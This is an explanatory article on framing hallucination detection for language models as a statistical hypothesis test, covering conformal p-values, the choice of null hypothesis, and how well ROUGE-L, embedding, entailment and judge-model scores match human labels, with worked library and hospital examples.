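# Hallucination detection as a hypothesis test on semantic dissimilarity to a reference answer

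## Hallucination, reference answers and hypothesis tests

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that replies to what a user types. Some replies read well but are wrong. Researchers call these hallucinations, and hallucination detection means finding them, preferably before anyone acts on them. One approach treats detection as a hypothesis test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether the evidence against a claim is strong enough to reject it. People first verify a reference answer to a question. A dissimilarity score, S, then measures how much the model's answer differs in meaning from the reference, and the answer counts as a hallucination if S is greater than a chosen threshold, c.

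### Two meanings of hallucination

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, use "hallucination" to mean any nonfactual content. A model hallucinates in this sense if it names Sydney as the capital of Australia, an error anyone can confirm with an atlas.

In its other common sense, a hallucination is a statement with no support in a source that the user supplied. Suppose a doctor asks a model to summarise a referral letter, and the summary includes the sentence "the patient takes aspirin daily", but the letter does not mention aspirin. The sentence is a hallucination in this sense even if the patient does take aspirin. A statement can also be false despite having full support in the source. For example, if the letter gives the wrong dose of a drug, a faithful summary will repeat the error.

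*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) divides research on factuality the same way, into work on whether a response stays within a supplied document or image and work on whether a model gets facts about the world right, from memory or with web search. A model can improve at one and get worse at the other. In the paper's December 2025 results, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions answerable from memory (76.4% to 63.2%) but lower on staying within a document (69.0% to 74.2%).

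Comparison with a reference answer comes closer to the first meaning, but it is only a proxy for it. An answer with S at most c counts as acceptable, which means only that it is close enough to the answer people verified. If the verified answer is false, a model that repeats the mistake gives an acceptable answer, and a model that gets the fact right may appear to hallucinate.

### Reference answers and grading

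A question-answering dataset is a list of questions, each with a reference answer. The one described in Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* has 1,000 questions on politics, science, art, sports and other topics. Dates, people and numbers each make up about a fifth of the answers. Google built the dataset from an earlier OpenAI one by removing near-duplicate questions and balancing the topics. Google also improved the accuracy of the answer key, since reference answers can be wrong.

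Cheng and colleagues describe a similar set of 2,104 question-answer pairs, which people also checked. Each answer must be a single fact that Wikipedia states explicitly. They require this because nearly every language model has probably trained on Wikipedia, so a wrong answer suggests that the model failed to recall a fact from its training data.

Models usually reply in sentences with varying amounts of extra detail, rather than with a bare date or name, so comparing a reply with the reference answer letter by letter would mark many correct answers wrong. The usual solution is a grader model, a second language model instructed to check whether the reply contains the right information. On SimpleQA Verified, the grader labels each reply "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". The third grade exists because replying "I don't know" does less harm than inventing an answer.

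Evaluators can choose how to score the third grade, given to questions the model declines. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 200 wrong and declines 200, Epoch AI would report 60%, the share of all questions answered correctly. Google's method also calculates the share correct among attempted questions, here 600 of 800, or 75%, and takes the harmonic mean of the two figures, about 67%.

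Longer answers need a longer reference. For questions about images, Cheng and colleagues had annotators write a rubric, a list of relevant facts with the essential ones marked. A judge model then checks whether a response covers the essential facts and whether anything in it contradicts the rubric, common knowledge or the image. One question showed a Mexican locomotive and asked what it was and when it was introduced. The rubric gave 1949. The tested model named the locomotive correctly but dated its model line to 1939 and said this particular unit was built in 1945. The judge found that both dates contradicted the rubric. Its verdict on the 1939 date is doubtful, since a model line can easily be ten years older than one locomotive's introduction. A grader that compares texts can find a contradiction where the texts are only describing slightly different things.

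### How often leading models are wrong

A current figure comes from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. It covers business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. According to the company's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model answers each of the 3,000 open questions once, without tools such as web search.

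At the start of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 68% of its answers correct. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, was 46, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and then OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top places for accuracy (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

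The most accurate model did not have the fewest wrong answers. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a "hallucination rate" of 11%, which Artificial Analysis defines as incorrect answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. These two numbers imply that Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and only about 5% wrong, and declined to answer most of the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 has a hallucination rate of roughly two thirds, which is the share of its responses other than correct ones that were wrong, not the share of all its answers. All these figures are for difficult questions, because version 1.1 dropped the ones that had become easy for models. Error rates on everyday questions are probably lower.

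Computing any of these numbers requires reference answers. A company that deploys a model has none for its customers' future questions, which is why, as Bouchard and Chauhan observe, comparison with verified texts usually happens before deployment. After deployment, there are often too many answers for people to check them all. Anyone flagging bad answers at that stage must rely on indirect evidence and will sometimes be wrong. Hypothesis testing lets them choose in advance how often they will make one type of error.

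### Hypothesis tests by example

Suppose a library runs a chatbot, and its staff hold reference answers to 1,200 past questions. Comparison with the references shows that 1,000 of the chatbot's answers were acceptable and 200 were hallucinated. The staff also put each question to the chatbot ten more times and count how many of the ten replies disagree with the original answer. That count needs no reference, so they can get it for new questions as well. The invented results are these:

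| Replies that disagree, out of ten | Acceptable answers | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 950 | 80 |
| 7 | 30 | 30 |
| 8 | 15 | 40 |
| 9 or 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 |

Now a visitor asks a new question, and eight of the ten repeated replies disagree with the chatbot's answer. The null hypothesis, which the staff will keep unless the evidence against it is strong, is that the answer is acceptable. The alternative hypothesis is that the answer is hallucinated.

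The p-value is the probability of seeing evidence at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. Of the 1,000 acceptable answers, 20 had eight or more disagreements, so the p-value is 0.02 if those 1,000 are representative of acceptable answers in general. The staff compare it with the significance level, α, which they fixed in advance. With α at 0.05, they reject the null hypothesis and flag the answer.

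At that level, the rule flags every answer with seven or more disagreements. It wrongly flags 50 of the 1,000 acceptable answers, a false alarm rate (or Type I error rate) of 5%. It also flags 120 of the 200 hallucinated answers, and this share, 60%, is the test's power. Lowering the false alarm rate also lowers the power. If the staff lower α to 0.02, they flag only answers with eight or more disagreements, and power falls to 45%.

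People often misread a p-value of 0.02 as a 2% chance that the answer is acceptable. Suppose that 900 of the chatbot's next 1,000 answers are acceptable and 100 are hallucinated. With α at 0.05, the staff will flag about 45 of the acceptable answers and 60 of the hallucinated ones. So 45 of the 105 flags, or 43%, are mistaken, even though the false alarm rate is the 5% the staff asked for. This share rises as hallucinations become rarer. An unflagged answer may also be hallucinated, as 40 of the 895 are here.

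Real detectors show the same pattern. When Cheng and colleagues checked their judge model for contradictions against human annotators, it caught about 78% of the contradictions that people had found and flagged about 18% of the material that people had passed. People agreed with 63% of its flags. The 18% false alarm rate was observed rather than set beforehand, whereas someone designing a hypothesis test chooses the false alarm rate first and accepts whatever power results.

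### Calibration sets, exchangeability and ranking

The library's 1,200 past questions, with their reference answers and the chatbot's answers, are a calibration set, meaning cases kept aside to set the decision rule. Many textbook tests calculate p-values by assuming that the data follow a known distribution, such as the bell curve. There is little reason to expect disagreement counts, or most other numbers computed from a language model, to follow any such distribution. Conformal prediction, a family of methods developed to address this difficulty, relies on ranking instead.

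A detector gives 99 acceptable answers from the calibration set and one new answer each a score that tends to be higher for hallucinations. If no two scores tie and the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution, then the new answer is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the ranking. Its chance of landing among the top five is therefore 5%.

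So a rule that flags a new answer whenever it ranks in the top five has a false alarm rate of 5%. This holds even if the scores don't follow a bell curve and the cases aren't independent. The cases only need to be exchangeable, like names drawn from a hat without putting any back, where each draw changes what is left for the next. The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new answers, so a library with an unlucky set of 99 cases can have a somewhat higher rate.

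Ranking does not increase the test's power. If the staff gave every answer a random number, the top-five rule would still flag 5% of acceptable answers, but it would also flag only 5% of hallucinated ones. The test's usefulness depends on how well the number separates hallucinated answers from acceptable ones.

The test depends on the assumption of exchangeability, which small changes can break. In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding a short instruction to each SimpleQA Verified question, urging models to guess when unsure. Without it, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2% of the time. With it, refusals fell from an average of 15% to under 1% across the models Epoch AI retested, and it retired the old scores. A calibration set collected before such a change would be a poor guide to answers given afterward, even with the same model and questions. Leaked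 questions can also break the assumption. Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was exposed to the dataset before the test, and such a model would look more reliable on the calibration questions than on new ones.

Public datasets also differ from ordinary use because their makers deliberately choose hard questions. The original SimpleQA questions were difficult for GPT-4, and Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that were difficult for a group of open models, on the less common of the topics that users ask about. People who use a library's chatbot don't choose their questions for difficulty. A model's answers probably vary more on hard questions, even when they are acceptable. If so, a cut-off set on a public dataset will be too high for ordinary visitors' questions, and more hallucinations will get through than the staff expect.

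## Stating the null hypothesis when the reference answer is missing

In the library example, the null hypothesis was that the chatbot's answer is acceptable. Tian and Shen (2026), in *Generative Score Inference for Multimodal Data*, state this in terms of the dissimilarity score:

H0: S(y, answer) ≤ c  against  H1: S(y, answer) > c

Here y is the reference answer. Tian and Shen use a score between 0 and 1 and set the threshold c at 0.7, so an answer that scores 0.5 is acceptable and one that scores 0.8 is a hallucination. Rejecting H0 means flagging the answer as a hallucination.

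### With and without the reference answer

Anyone who has the reference answer can calculate S and compare it with c. If S is 0.8, H0 is known to be false and no inference is needed. The verdict on the model's answer may still be wrong because the reference is wrong or the score is crude, but changing the significance level will not fix these measurement problems.

After deployment there is no reference answer, so the library's staff have to predict S from the question, the model's answer and their records of past cases. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, also sorts detection methods by whether an external reference is available.

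Statisticians treat the unknown score S as random. The question is one draw from all those visitors might ask, and the reference is one from the answers a careful checker might write. Even for the same question and model answer, two checkers could word the reference differently and so produce different scores.

Tian and Shen predict S from older question-answer pairs with verified references. They consider their experiment most relevant to fields that keep audited records of past responses, and less relevant to services that have no references.

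### A hypothesis about a single case

Most textbook hypotheses concern a parameter, a fixed number that describes a whole population. In a drug trial, researchers might test the claim that a pill lowers blood pressure no more than a placebo does, on average. That claim is either true or false, and repeating the trial doesn't change which.

H0 is different because it concerns the outcome of one case. It may be true of the chatbot's answer to one visitor and false of its answer to the next. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, call such claims random hypotheses. Their examples include drug molecules and job applicants, where an employer wants to know before the interview whether a particular applicant will prove qualified.

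Their p-values work as follows. Suppose the library's staff have a formula that predicts S without the reference, and that c is 0.7. For a new answer, the formula predicts 0.9, so the answer can be acceptable only if its actual S is at least 0.2 below the prediction. The staff have 999 calibration cases for which they know both the predicted and the actual S. In 19 of them, the actual S was more than 0.2 below the prediction. The staff add the new case to both counts, which gives a p-value of 20 out of 1,000, or 0.02.

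If the new answer is acceptable and gets a p-value of 0.02 or less, its own shortfall must be one of the 20 largest among the 1,000 cases. When the cases are exchangeable, its shortfall ranks that high 2% of the time. So the chance that an answer is acceptable and gets a p-value of 0.02 or less is at most 2%.

An ordinary test limits how often it rejects the null hypothesis in cases where the null is true. Jin and Candès instead limit how often, out of all cases, the null is true and the test rejects it. *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (2025), which builds on their work, warns that this is "not the usual statistical conservatism".

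At a level of 5%, their guarantee allows 50 false flags per 1,000 answers. If 900 of those answers are acceptable, at most 5.6% of the acceptable ones are flagged, which is close to the ordinary guarantee of 5%. But if only 100 are acceptable, the test could flag half of them and still meet the guarantee. In general, the ordinary error rate can be as high as α divided by the share of cases in which the null is true. The ranking rule in the previous section doesn't have this problem, because it compares a new answer only with acceptable calibration answers.

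Strictly speaking, the 0.02 is not a p-value for H0. Zhu and Simeone (2026) explain in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* that a conformal p-value of this kind tests the related claim that the calibration scores and the new case's score are exchangeable when c replaces the missing outcome. In the example, the staff suppose that S is exactly 0.7 and check whether a shortfall of 0.2 would be unusual compared with the 999 known ones. It would be, and a value of S below 0.7 would make the shortfall larger, so the low p-value is indirect evidence against every acceptable value of S. Zhu and Simeone propose replacing p-values with e-variables, which average at most 1 when the null is true, but theirs test the same exchangeability claim.

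### Three possible null hypotheses

Tian and Shen's null hypothesis for question answering is that the answer is acceptable. The mistake they limit is therefore the false alarm.

Nie, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *FACTTEST*, use the opposite null hypothesis, that the model does not answer the question correctly. Rejecting this null certifies the answer, so a Type I error means accepting a hallucination as truthful. If the evidence is too weak to reject the null, the model replies that it is unsure. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, also certify an output by rejecting the null that it is unacceptable. Tian and Shen reverse their own null for image captions, because there they want to identify the images that a model has captioned well.

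The choice of null also determines which calibration cases a tester needs. Nie and colleagues set their cut-off using only answers known to be wrong. By their formula, a tester who wants to be 95% confident that no more than 5% of wrong answers will pass needs at least 59 wrong answers in the calibration set (0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05). If a model is wrong 2% of the time, the tester would have to check about 3,000 of its answers to find that many.

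A third null hypothesis is about the distributions of reference-free signals and makes no direct claim about the answer. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, calculate several of these signals for a prompt, such as how much the meaning varies among repeated answers. Their null is that the signals follow the same distributions as for prompts that the model answers well. Because this null is a claim about distributions, it isn't random in Jin and Candès's sense, and the false alarm rate has its ordinary meaning.

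This null can be true even when the answer a user sees is wrong. In their experiments, Li and colleagues counted a prompt as answered well if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers shared enough wording with the reference, so a user might still see one that didn't. The signals can also look normal when every answer is wrong, because a model that repeats one misconception 20 times shows little variation. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) makes a similar point about conformal tests in general, which check whether new data resemble the reference data and can't detect whether a statistical model is wrong about both.

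| Null hypothesis | Rejecting it means | Mistake that the test limits |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is acceptable | Flagging the answer | Flagging an acceptable answer |
| The answer is unacceptable | Certifying the answer | Certifying a hallucinated answer |
| The prompt's signals look like those of prompts answered well | Flagging the prompt | Flagging a prompt that the model answers well |

### Choosing the null by the costlier mistake

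Jerzy Neyman, who developed this theory of testing with Egon Pearson, wrote that "with rare exceptions, the importance of the two errors is different". Kubiak, Kawalec and Kiersztyn (2021) quote him in *Neyman-Pearson Hypothesis Testing, Epistemic Reliability and Pragmatic Value-Laden Asymmetric Error Risks* and explain how this affects the choice of null hypothesis. A tester can set the Type I error rate at will but has much less control over the Type II rate, the share of false nulls that the test fails to reject, so the null should be whichever claim it would be worse to reject wrongly. In an example about a medical risk, Neyman took "a risk exists" as the claim to test.

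Which mistake is worse depends on the circumstances. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024) recounts that Neyman and Pearson compared the choice to a criminal trial. How bad it is to convict an innocent person depends partly on whether the punishment is death or a fine.

When doctors at a hospital ask a language model about drug doses, a hallucinated dose could kill a patient, whereas withholding a correct one means a pharmacist has to spend a few minutes looking it up. The null hypothesis should therefore be that the answer is unacceptable.

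To see what difference this makes, suppose the hospital's calibration results match the library's, with 1,000 acceptable answers and 200 hallucinated ones. Suppose also that when the staff repeated each question ten times, no reply disagreed with the original answer for 500 of the acceptable answers and 10 of the hallucinated ones. An answer with no disagreements then has a p-value of 10 out of 200, or 0.05, under the null that it is hallucinated. With α at 0.05, the hospital certifies these answers and sends all the others to the pharmacist. The table gives the expected results for 1,000 new answers, of which 900 are acceptable, next to those of the library's original test:

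| Null hypothesis, with α at 0.05 | Answers sent for checking or given a warning | Hallucinated answers that get through |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is acceptable | 105 | 40 |
| The answer is unacceptable | 545 | 5 |

Reversing the null prevents 35 hallucinated doses from reaching doctors but gives the pharmacist 440 more answers to check, which is probably worthwhile for a hospital.

Taking "the answer is unacceptable" as the null would be a bad choice for an app that answers film trivia, where a wrong answer does almost no harm. The app would attach warnings to more than half its answers, and 450 of the 545 warnings would be on acceptable ones. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that frequent false positives can cause alert fatigue and erode trust in a system. Users who learn to ignore the warnings get no benefit from the correct ones. The app's makers should take "the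 answer is acceptable" as the null, which limits false alarms and produces 105 warnings.

The choice of null determines whether the test fixes the false alarm rate or the share of hallucinations it misses. Both tests apply a cut-off to the same count of disagreements, and the hospital could have reached the same cut-off by keeping the library's null and raising α to 0.5, since half the acceptable answers have at least one disagreement. But it would then have fixed its false alarm rate in advance, and the share of hallucinated doses getting through would have depended on the resulting cut-off.

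The hospital should also be clear about which error rate it wants to limit. Its test certifies 5% of hallucinated answers, but only 5 of the 455 answers it certifies, or about 1%, are hallucinated. *COIN* (2025), another method for deciding which answers to accept, bounds the second rate, the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. The two rates can differ widely. If 900 of the 1,000 answers were hallucinated, the same test would certify 45 of them along with 50 acceptable ones, so nearly half of the certified answers would be wrong.

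### Answers that the test does not flag

Failing to reject the null hypothesis that an answer is acceptable does not show that the answer is acceptable, let alone correct, because the evidence against it may have been weak.

Kubiak and colleagues distinguish two ways of reading such a result. In one, a test can reject the null but never support it. In the other, which comes from Neyman and Pearson, researchers can accept the null with a stated probability of doing so wrongly. In the library example, that probability is 40%, because the test misses 40% of hallucinated answers. Putting a green tick on every unflagged answer in an interface would overstate what the test supports.

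Limiting one type of error does not limit the other. Rava and Gang (2026) demonstrate this in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, using data on criminal reoffending. They applied a standard method that limits the Type I error rate to 25%. That rate mostly stayed below the limit, but the Type II error rate was well above 25%. When the two groups overlap too much, no rule that must classify every case can keep both rates low.

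Their remedy is to add a third outcome, "indecision", for cases that are too uncertain to call, and to limit both error rates among the cases that get a decision. For the library, this could mean certifying answers with no disagreements, flagging those with seven or more and sending the rest to a librarian. Of the 1,000 acceptable calibration answers, 550 would get a decision, and 50 of those decisions (9%) would be wrong. Of the 200 hallucinated answers, 130 would get a decision, and 10 of those (8%) would be wrong. Both rates are above 5%, even though each cut-off came from a test at the 5% level, because the undecided answers no longer count in the totals. Rava and Gang's method avoids this problem by choosing the two cut-offs together.

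### Two gaps between the test and the truth

One of Tian and Shen's test questions was "Who is on blink 182 album cover?" The reference answer describes a woman in a nurse's uniform on the cover of *Enema of the State*. The language model's answer, that the band members were on the cover, had an S of 0.883, above the threshold of 0.7, so it counted as a hallucination.

The question doesn't name an album, though, and Blink-182 has released several, so an accurate description of a different cover could also have scored above 0.7. S therefore doesn't directly measure factual truth. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a simpler case, in which a model's answer is valid but missing from the list of accepted wordings, and concludes that a mismatch with the reference does not by itself establish a hallucination.

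The other gap is between predicted and actual S. The actual value, 0.883, was computed from the reference answer, which a detector in use would not have. Without it, Tian and Shen's method estimated only a 0.117 probability that S was above 0.7. It flagged the answer anyway because their calibration had set the cut-off at 0.078. They attribute this success to the method's measuring how far the answer was from the reference, but the decision used only the prediction. The prediction was not necessarily a bad one. If the estimates are accurate, about 12 in 100 answers with an estimate of 0.117 should be hallucinated, so most of the answers flagged at around this level are acceptable.

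Narrowing one gap does little to narrow the other. A perfect predictor of S would reproduce every error in the reference answers, and S would still be unknown for new questions even if the existing references were perfect. The test's error rates cover only the second gap, the uncertainty about S, because they define a good answer as one with S at most c. Suppose that 90 of 100 false answers have an S above c and that the test flags 54 (60%) of those. If it also flags one of the other ten, that flag counts as a false alarm, even though the answer is false.

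## Choosing a score for how far an answer is from its reference

The method used to calculate S affects how closely it matches factual truth. Testers can count the words that the answer shares with the reference, compare numerical representations of the two texts, check whether the reference implies the answer, or ask another language model to judge the answer against the reference. These methods often disagree, and a threshold that suits one can be useless for another.

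### Word overlap

ROUGE-L, a measure that researchers developed for grading summaries, looks for the longest common subsequence. This is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If the series has L words, the reference has m and the answer has n, then L/n is the precision and L/m is the recall. Their harmonic mean, called F1, simplifies to 2L/(m + n), so the dissimilarity score is:

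S = 1 − 2L/(m + n)

S is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with no words in common. Tian and Shen mention it as a possible score for image captions.

Suppose the reference is "The bridge opened in 1937", which has five words, and the bridge really did take four years to build.

| Answer | L | n | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1973 | 4 | 5 | 0.20 |
| The bridge did not open in 1937 | 4 | 7 | 0.33 |
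| 1937 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| It was 1937, after four years of construction | 1 | 8 | 0.85 |

With c at 0.7, both false answers pass because they repeat most of the reference, and the answer that gives only the year narrowly passes. The last answer is entirely true but counts as a hallucination because seven of its eight words do not appear in the reference.

Long answers generally get a high S, even when they are correct. If the reference is a single word and an n-word answer contains it, S is 1 − 2/(n + 1), which exceeds 0.7 once n reaches six. In one example from *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025), the reference for the date of *Pride and Prejudice* is "1813", and a model replies with a correct twelve-word sentence that also names Jane Austen. The formula gives this answer an S of 0.85. In another example from the paper, the reference is "24 episodes", and the wrong answer "23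 episodes" has an S of only 0.5.

Studies of hallucination detectors often label an answer as hallucinated when its ROUGE-L is below 0.3, which is equivalent to setting c = 0.7. Janiak and colleagues applied this rule to answers that Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave to questions people had typed into Google. By this rule, 7.8% of the answers were correct, while GPT-4o-mini, judging against the same references, marked 39.0% as correct. When the prompt included examples of short answers, the figures were closer (20.9% and 35.8%), and for Llama-3.1-8B they were nearly equal (28.1% and 29.2%). ROUGE-L seems to work much better when answers have the same short format as the references.

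Three people then checked 200 of Mistral's answers. They confirmed only 40% of the hallucinations flagged by the ROUGE-L rule, compared with 74% of those flagged by the judge. Each method flagged 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. The researchers deliberately picked cases on which the two methods disagreed, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary answers. The methods must have agreed on some of the 200, though, because otherwise exactly one of them would have flagged each wrong answer, and the two shares would add up to 100%. The paper also says in one place that ROUGE-L has high precision, but its own table contradicts this.

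Sensitivity to length also distorts the evaluation of detectors. An answer's length can itself be used as a detector, since measuring it requires no reference. Researchers often grade detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, where guessing gives 0.5. With ROUGE-L labels, the length of Mistral's answers to the Google questions had an AUROC of 0.934, better than any of the established detectors in the comparison. With the judge's labels, its AUROC was 0.634. The AUROC of perplexity, a measure of how improbable an answer's words are under the model, fell from 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels to 0.584 with the judge's. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop, but it is a 31% drop when the difference is divided by the starting value instead of the lower one.

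A bad choice of the score S can make the gap between predicted and actual S smaller than a better choice would. A team that picked the score its detector predicted most accurately might therefore end up with a detector that predicts answer length.

### Embedding distance and BERTScore

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector. Its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. If u is the embedding of the reference and v that of the answer, the usual dissimilarity score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them:

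S = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

S is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Scores for real texts cover much less of this range. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, found that for most embedding models, pairs of sentences people considered dissimilar had cosine similarities between 0.2 and 0.8. In the E5 family of models, they were between 0.6 and 1. S was therefore at most 0.4 for these pairs, so a threshold of 0.7 would flag none of them.

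Embeddings can recognise synonyms, which ROUGE-L can't. One question in Janiak and colleagues' data asks for something a topographic map shows. The reference is "relief" and the model answered "elevation", so word overlap gives an S of 1, but an embedding model has probably learned that the two words are related.

Negation is a serious weakness of embedding similarity. Cao compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a negated version and with a paraphrase that people rated as almost identical in meaning. Eight of nine embedding models placed the headline closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth rated them equal. The models did better across a larger dataset, where they rated a close paraphrase as more similar than the negation 77% of the time. But the similarity between a sentence and its negation was at least 0.6 for every model, so no negation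 would have exceeded a dissimilarity threshold of 0.7. Negation is even harder to detect in long texts. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding the words "very well" to a long sentence about research grants gave an S of 0.04, and negating one of the two versions reduced it to 0.02.

Numbers cause similar trouble. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two candidate answers that differed only in the number. On average the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time. With four-digit whole numbers the figure was 50%, the same as guessing, and text-embedding-3-small, the OpenAI model that Tian and Shen use, scored 50.6%. This task is harder than comparing an answer with a reference, because the model must recognise that 20 is over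 15, not just that two numbers differ. Still, the results give little reason to expect an embedding to place 1937 far from 1973.

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested the answer checker in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications on language models. By default, the checker accepts an answer if its cosine similarity to the reference is at least 0.8, which means S is at most 0.2. The checker accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding model. In a related test, changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in an instruction produced an S of only 0.04.

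The embeddings do contain some information about such reversals. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that kept as many of the original words, the two best embedding models distinguished the two with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90. In ordinary writing, though, a reversal may change one word while a paraphrase changes nearly all of them, so the difference in wording outweighs the difference in meaning. The main test set has only 80 pairs, all generated by one language model, so the exact rates may not hold for other texts. None of these studies reports separate results for names, though a wrong name is probably one of the most common errors in short answers.

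BERTScore compares embeddings of individual words instead of whole texts. (Strictly, it uses tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Each word's embedding depends on the words around it. For every word in the answer, the method finds the most similar word in the reference, and the average of these similarities is the precision, P. Doing the same for every word in the reference gives the recall, R. The dissimilarity score is:

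S = 1 − 2PR/(P + R)

Unlike ROUGE-L, BERTScore gives credit for synonyms, but it will probably still treat "1973" as a close match for "1937". Janiak and colleagues compared both measures with the judge's labels on three datasets. BERTScore agreed less well with the judge, with an AUROC of 0.769 for Llama's answers and 0.730 for Mistral's, compared with 0.878 and 0.825 for ROUGE-L.

### Entailment, absence and contradiction

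A natural language inference model estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Testers give it the reference as the premise and the answer as the claim to check, and calculate:

S = 1 − P(the reference entails the answer)

Unlike the scores above, this one depends on the direction of the comparison. "The bridge opened in 1937" entails "The bridge opened in the 1930s", but the second sentence does not entail the first.

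*SLPL SHROOM at SemEval2024 Task 06* (Fallah, Gooran and colleagues, 2024) tests several scores in a competition on detecting hallucinations in translations, definitions and paraphrases. Entailment classified about 78% of outputs correctly, compared with 66% to 71% for embedding distance and 57% to 70% for two small language models that rated the similarity. The probability of contradiction worked less well on the validation data. In these tasks the reference is a complete version of what the model should have written, so anything extra is likely to be a mistake.

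A reference answer to a factual question is usually much less complete. For example, "The bridge opened in 1937" neither entails nor rules out that construction took four years. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) distinguish two rules for labeling answers. An answer is hallucinated under "reference faithfulness" if it makes any claim the reference doesn't support, and under "factual correctness" only if it contradicts the reference or gets a specific, checkable detail wrong.

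| Answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 1937 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 1937, after four years of construction (true) | Hallucinated | Acceptable |
| 1937, after nine years of construction (false) | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| 1973 | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

The rules differ only when a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference omits. This happens often because chatbots tend to elaborate. But applying the factual rule requires outside knowledge, since the reference gives no way to tell whether four years or nine is correct.

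### Comparing the scores with human labels

To see how well each method matches human judgments of factual correctness, Valjakka and colleagues collected three small models' answers to 300 questions from three public datasets. One person labelled all 900 answers, checking Wikipedia and other public sources when the reference didn't settle a claim, and judged 401 of them hallucinated. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90% of them.

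Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by its maximum possible value, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. κ between the two people was 0.808. The table shows κ between each automatic method and the first person, with a column for each model that wrote the answers.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
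|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.353 | 0.473 | 0.385 |
| BERTScore | 0.318 | 0.486 | 0.394 |
| Strict entailment | 0.053 | 0.025 | 0.049 |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness rule | 0.306 | 0.240 | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.4, factual rule | 0.779 | 0.766 | 0.619 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness rule | 0.712 | 0.740 | 0.693 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual rule | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.706 |

For ROUGE-L and BERTScore, the researchers chose the cut-offs that best fitted the human labels on two thirds of the answers and tested them on the remaining third, rotating through all three parts. Both measures still agreed with the human labels far less than two people agreed with each other. The best cut-offs for ROUGE-L similarity were between 0.03 and 0.07, which puts c between 0.93 and 0.97. The answers were so long that setting c to 0.7 would probably have flagged most of the correct ones. At the higher values of c, ROUGE-L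 missed about half of the hallucinations.

Strict entailment, which required a probability of at least 0.5, made almost no mistakes of that kind, but it flagged 94% of the answers the person had accepted. Lowering the required probability to 0.01 raised κ to between 0.217 and 0.395, which is still low.

The seven judges were GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Claude Opus 4.7 and three small open models. Each judged every answer twice, once with instructions that stated the faithfulness rule and once with instructions that stated the factual rule. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 381 of the 499 acceptable answers under the faithfulness rule and only 76 under the factual rule, but the hallucinations it missed rose from 4 to 47. Claude Opus 4.7's wrong flags fell only from 84 to 54, because it had already accepted most true elaborations under the faithfulness rule.

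GPT-5.4 was arguably not making mistakes in the first case, since its instructions told it to flag unsupported claims. Claude Opus 4.7 behaved as if it had received the factual rule, and the study does not establish why. Testers have to find out which rule any judge model is applying.

Most of the other judges also agreed better with the person under the factual rule. The exception was Llama-3-8B, whose agreement fell on two of the three sets of answers. It missed 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinations, even though it had passed a check with six simple cases, so passing that check did not guarantee that a judge would apply the rule correctly to real answers.

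The two sets of instructions also differed in format, because only the factual one included a step-by-step decision procedure. Valjakka and colleagues tested all four combinations of rule and format with GPT-5-mini. Switching to the factual rule raised κ from 0.409 to 0.714 with short instructions and from 0.305 to 0.739 with structured ones. Adding structure to the factual rule raised κ by only 0.025.

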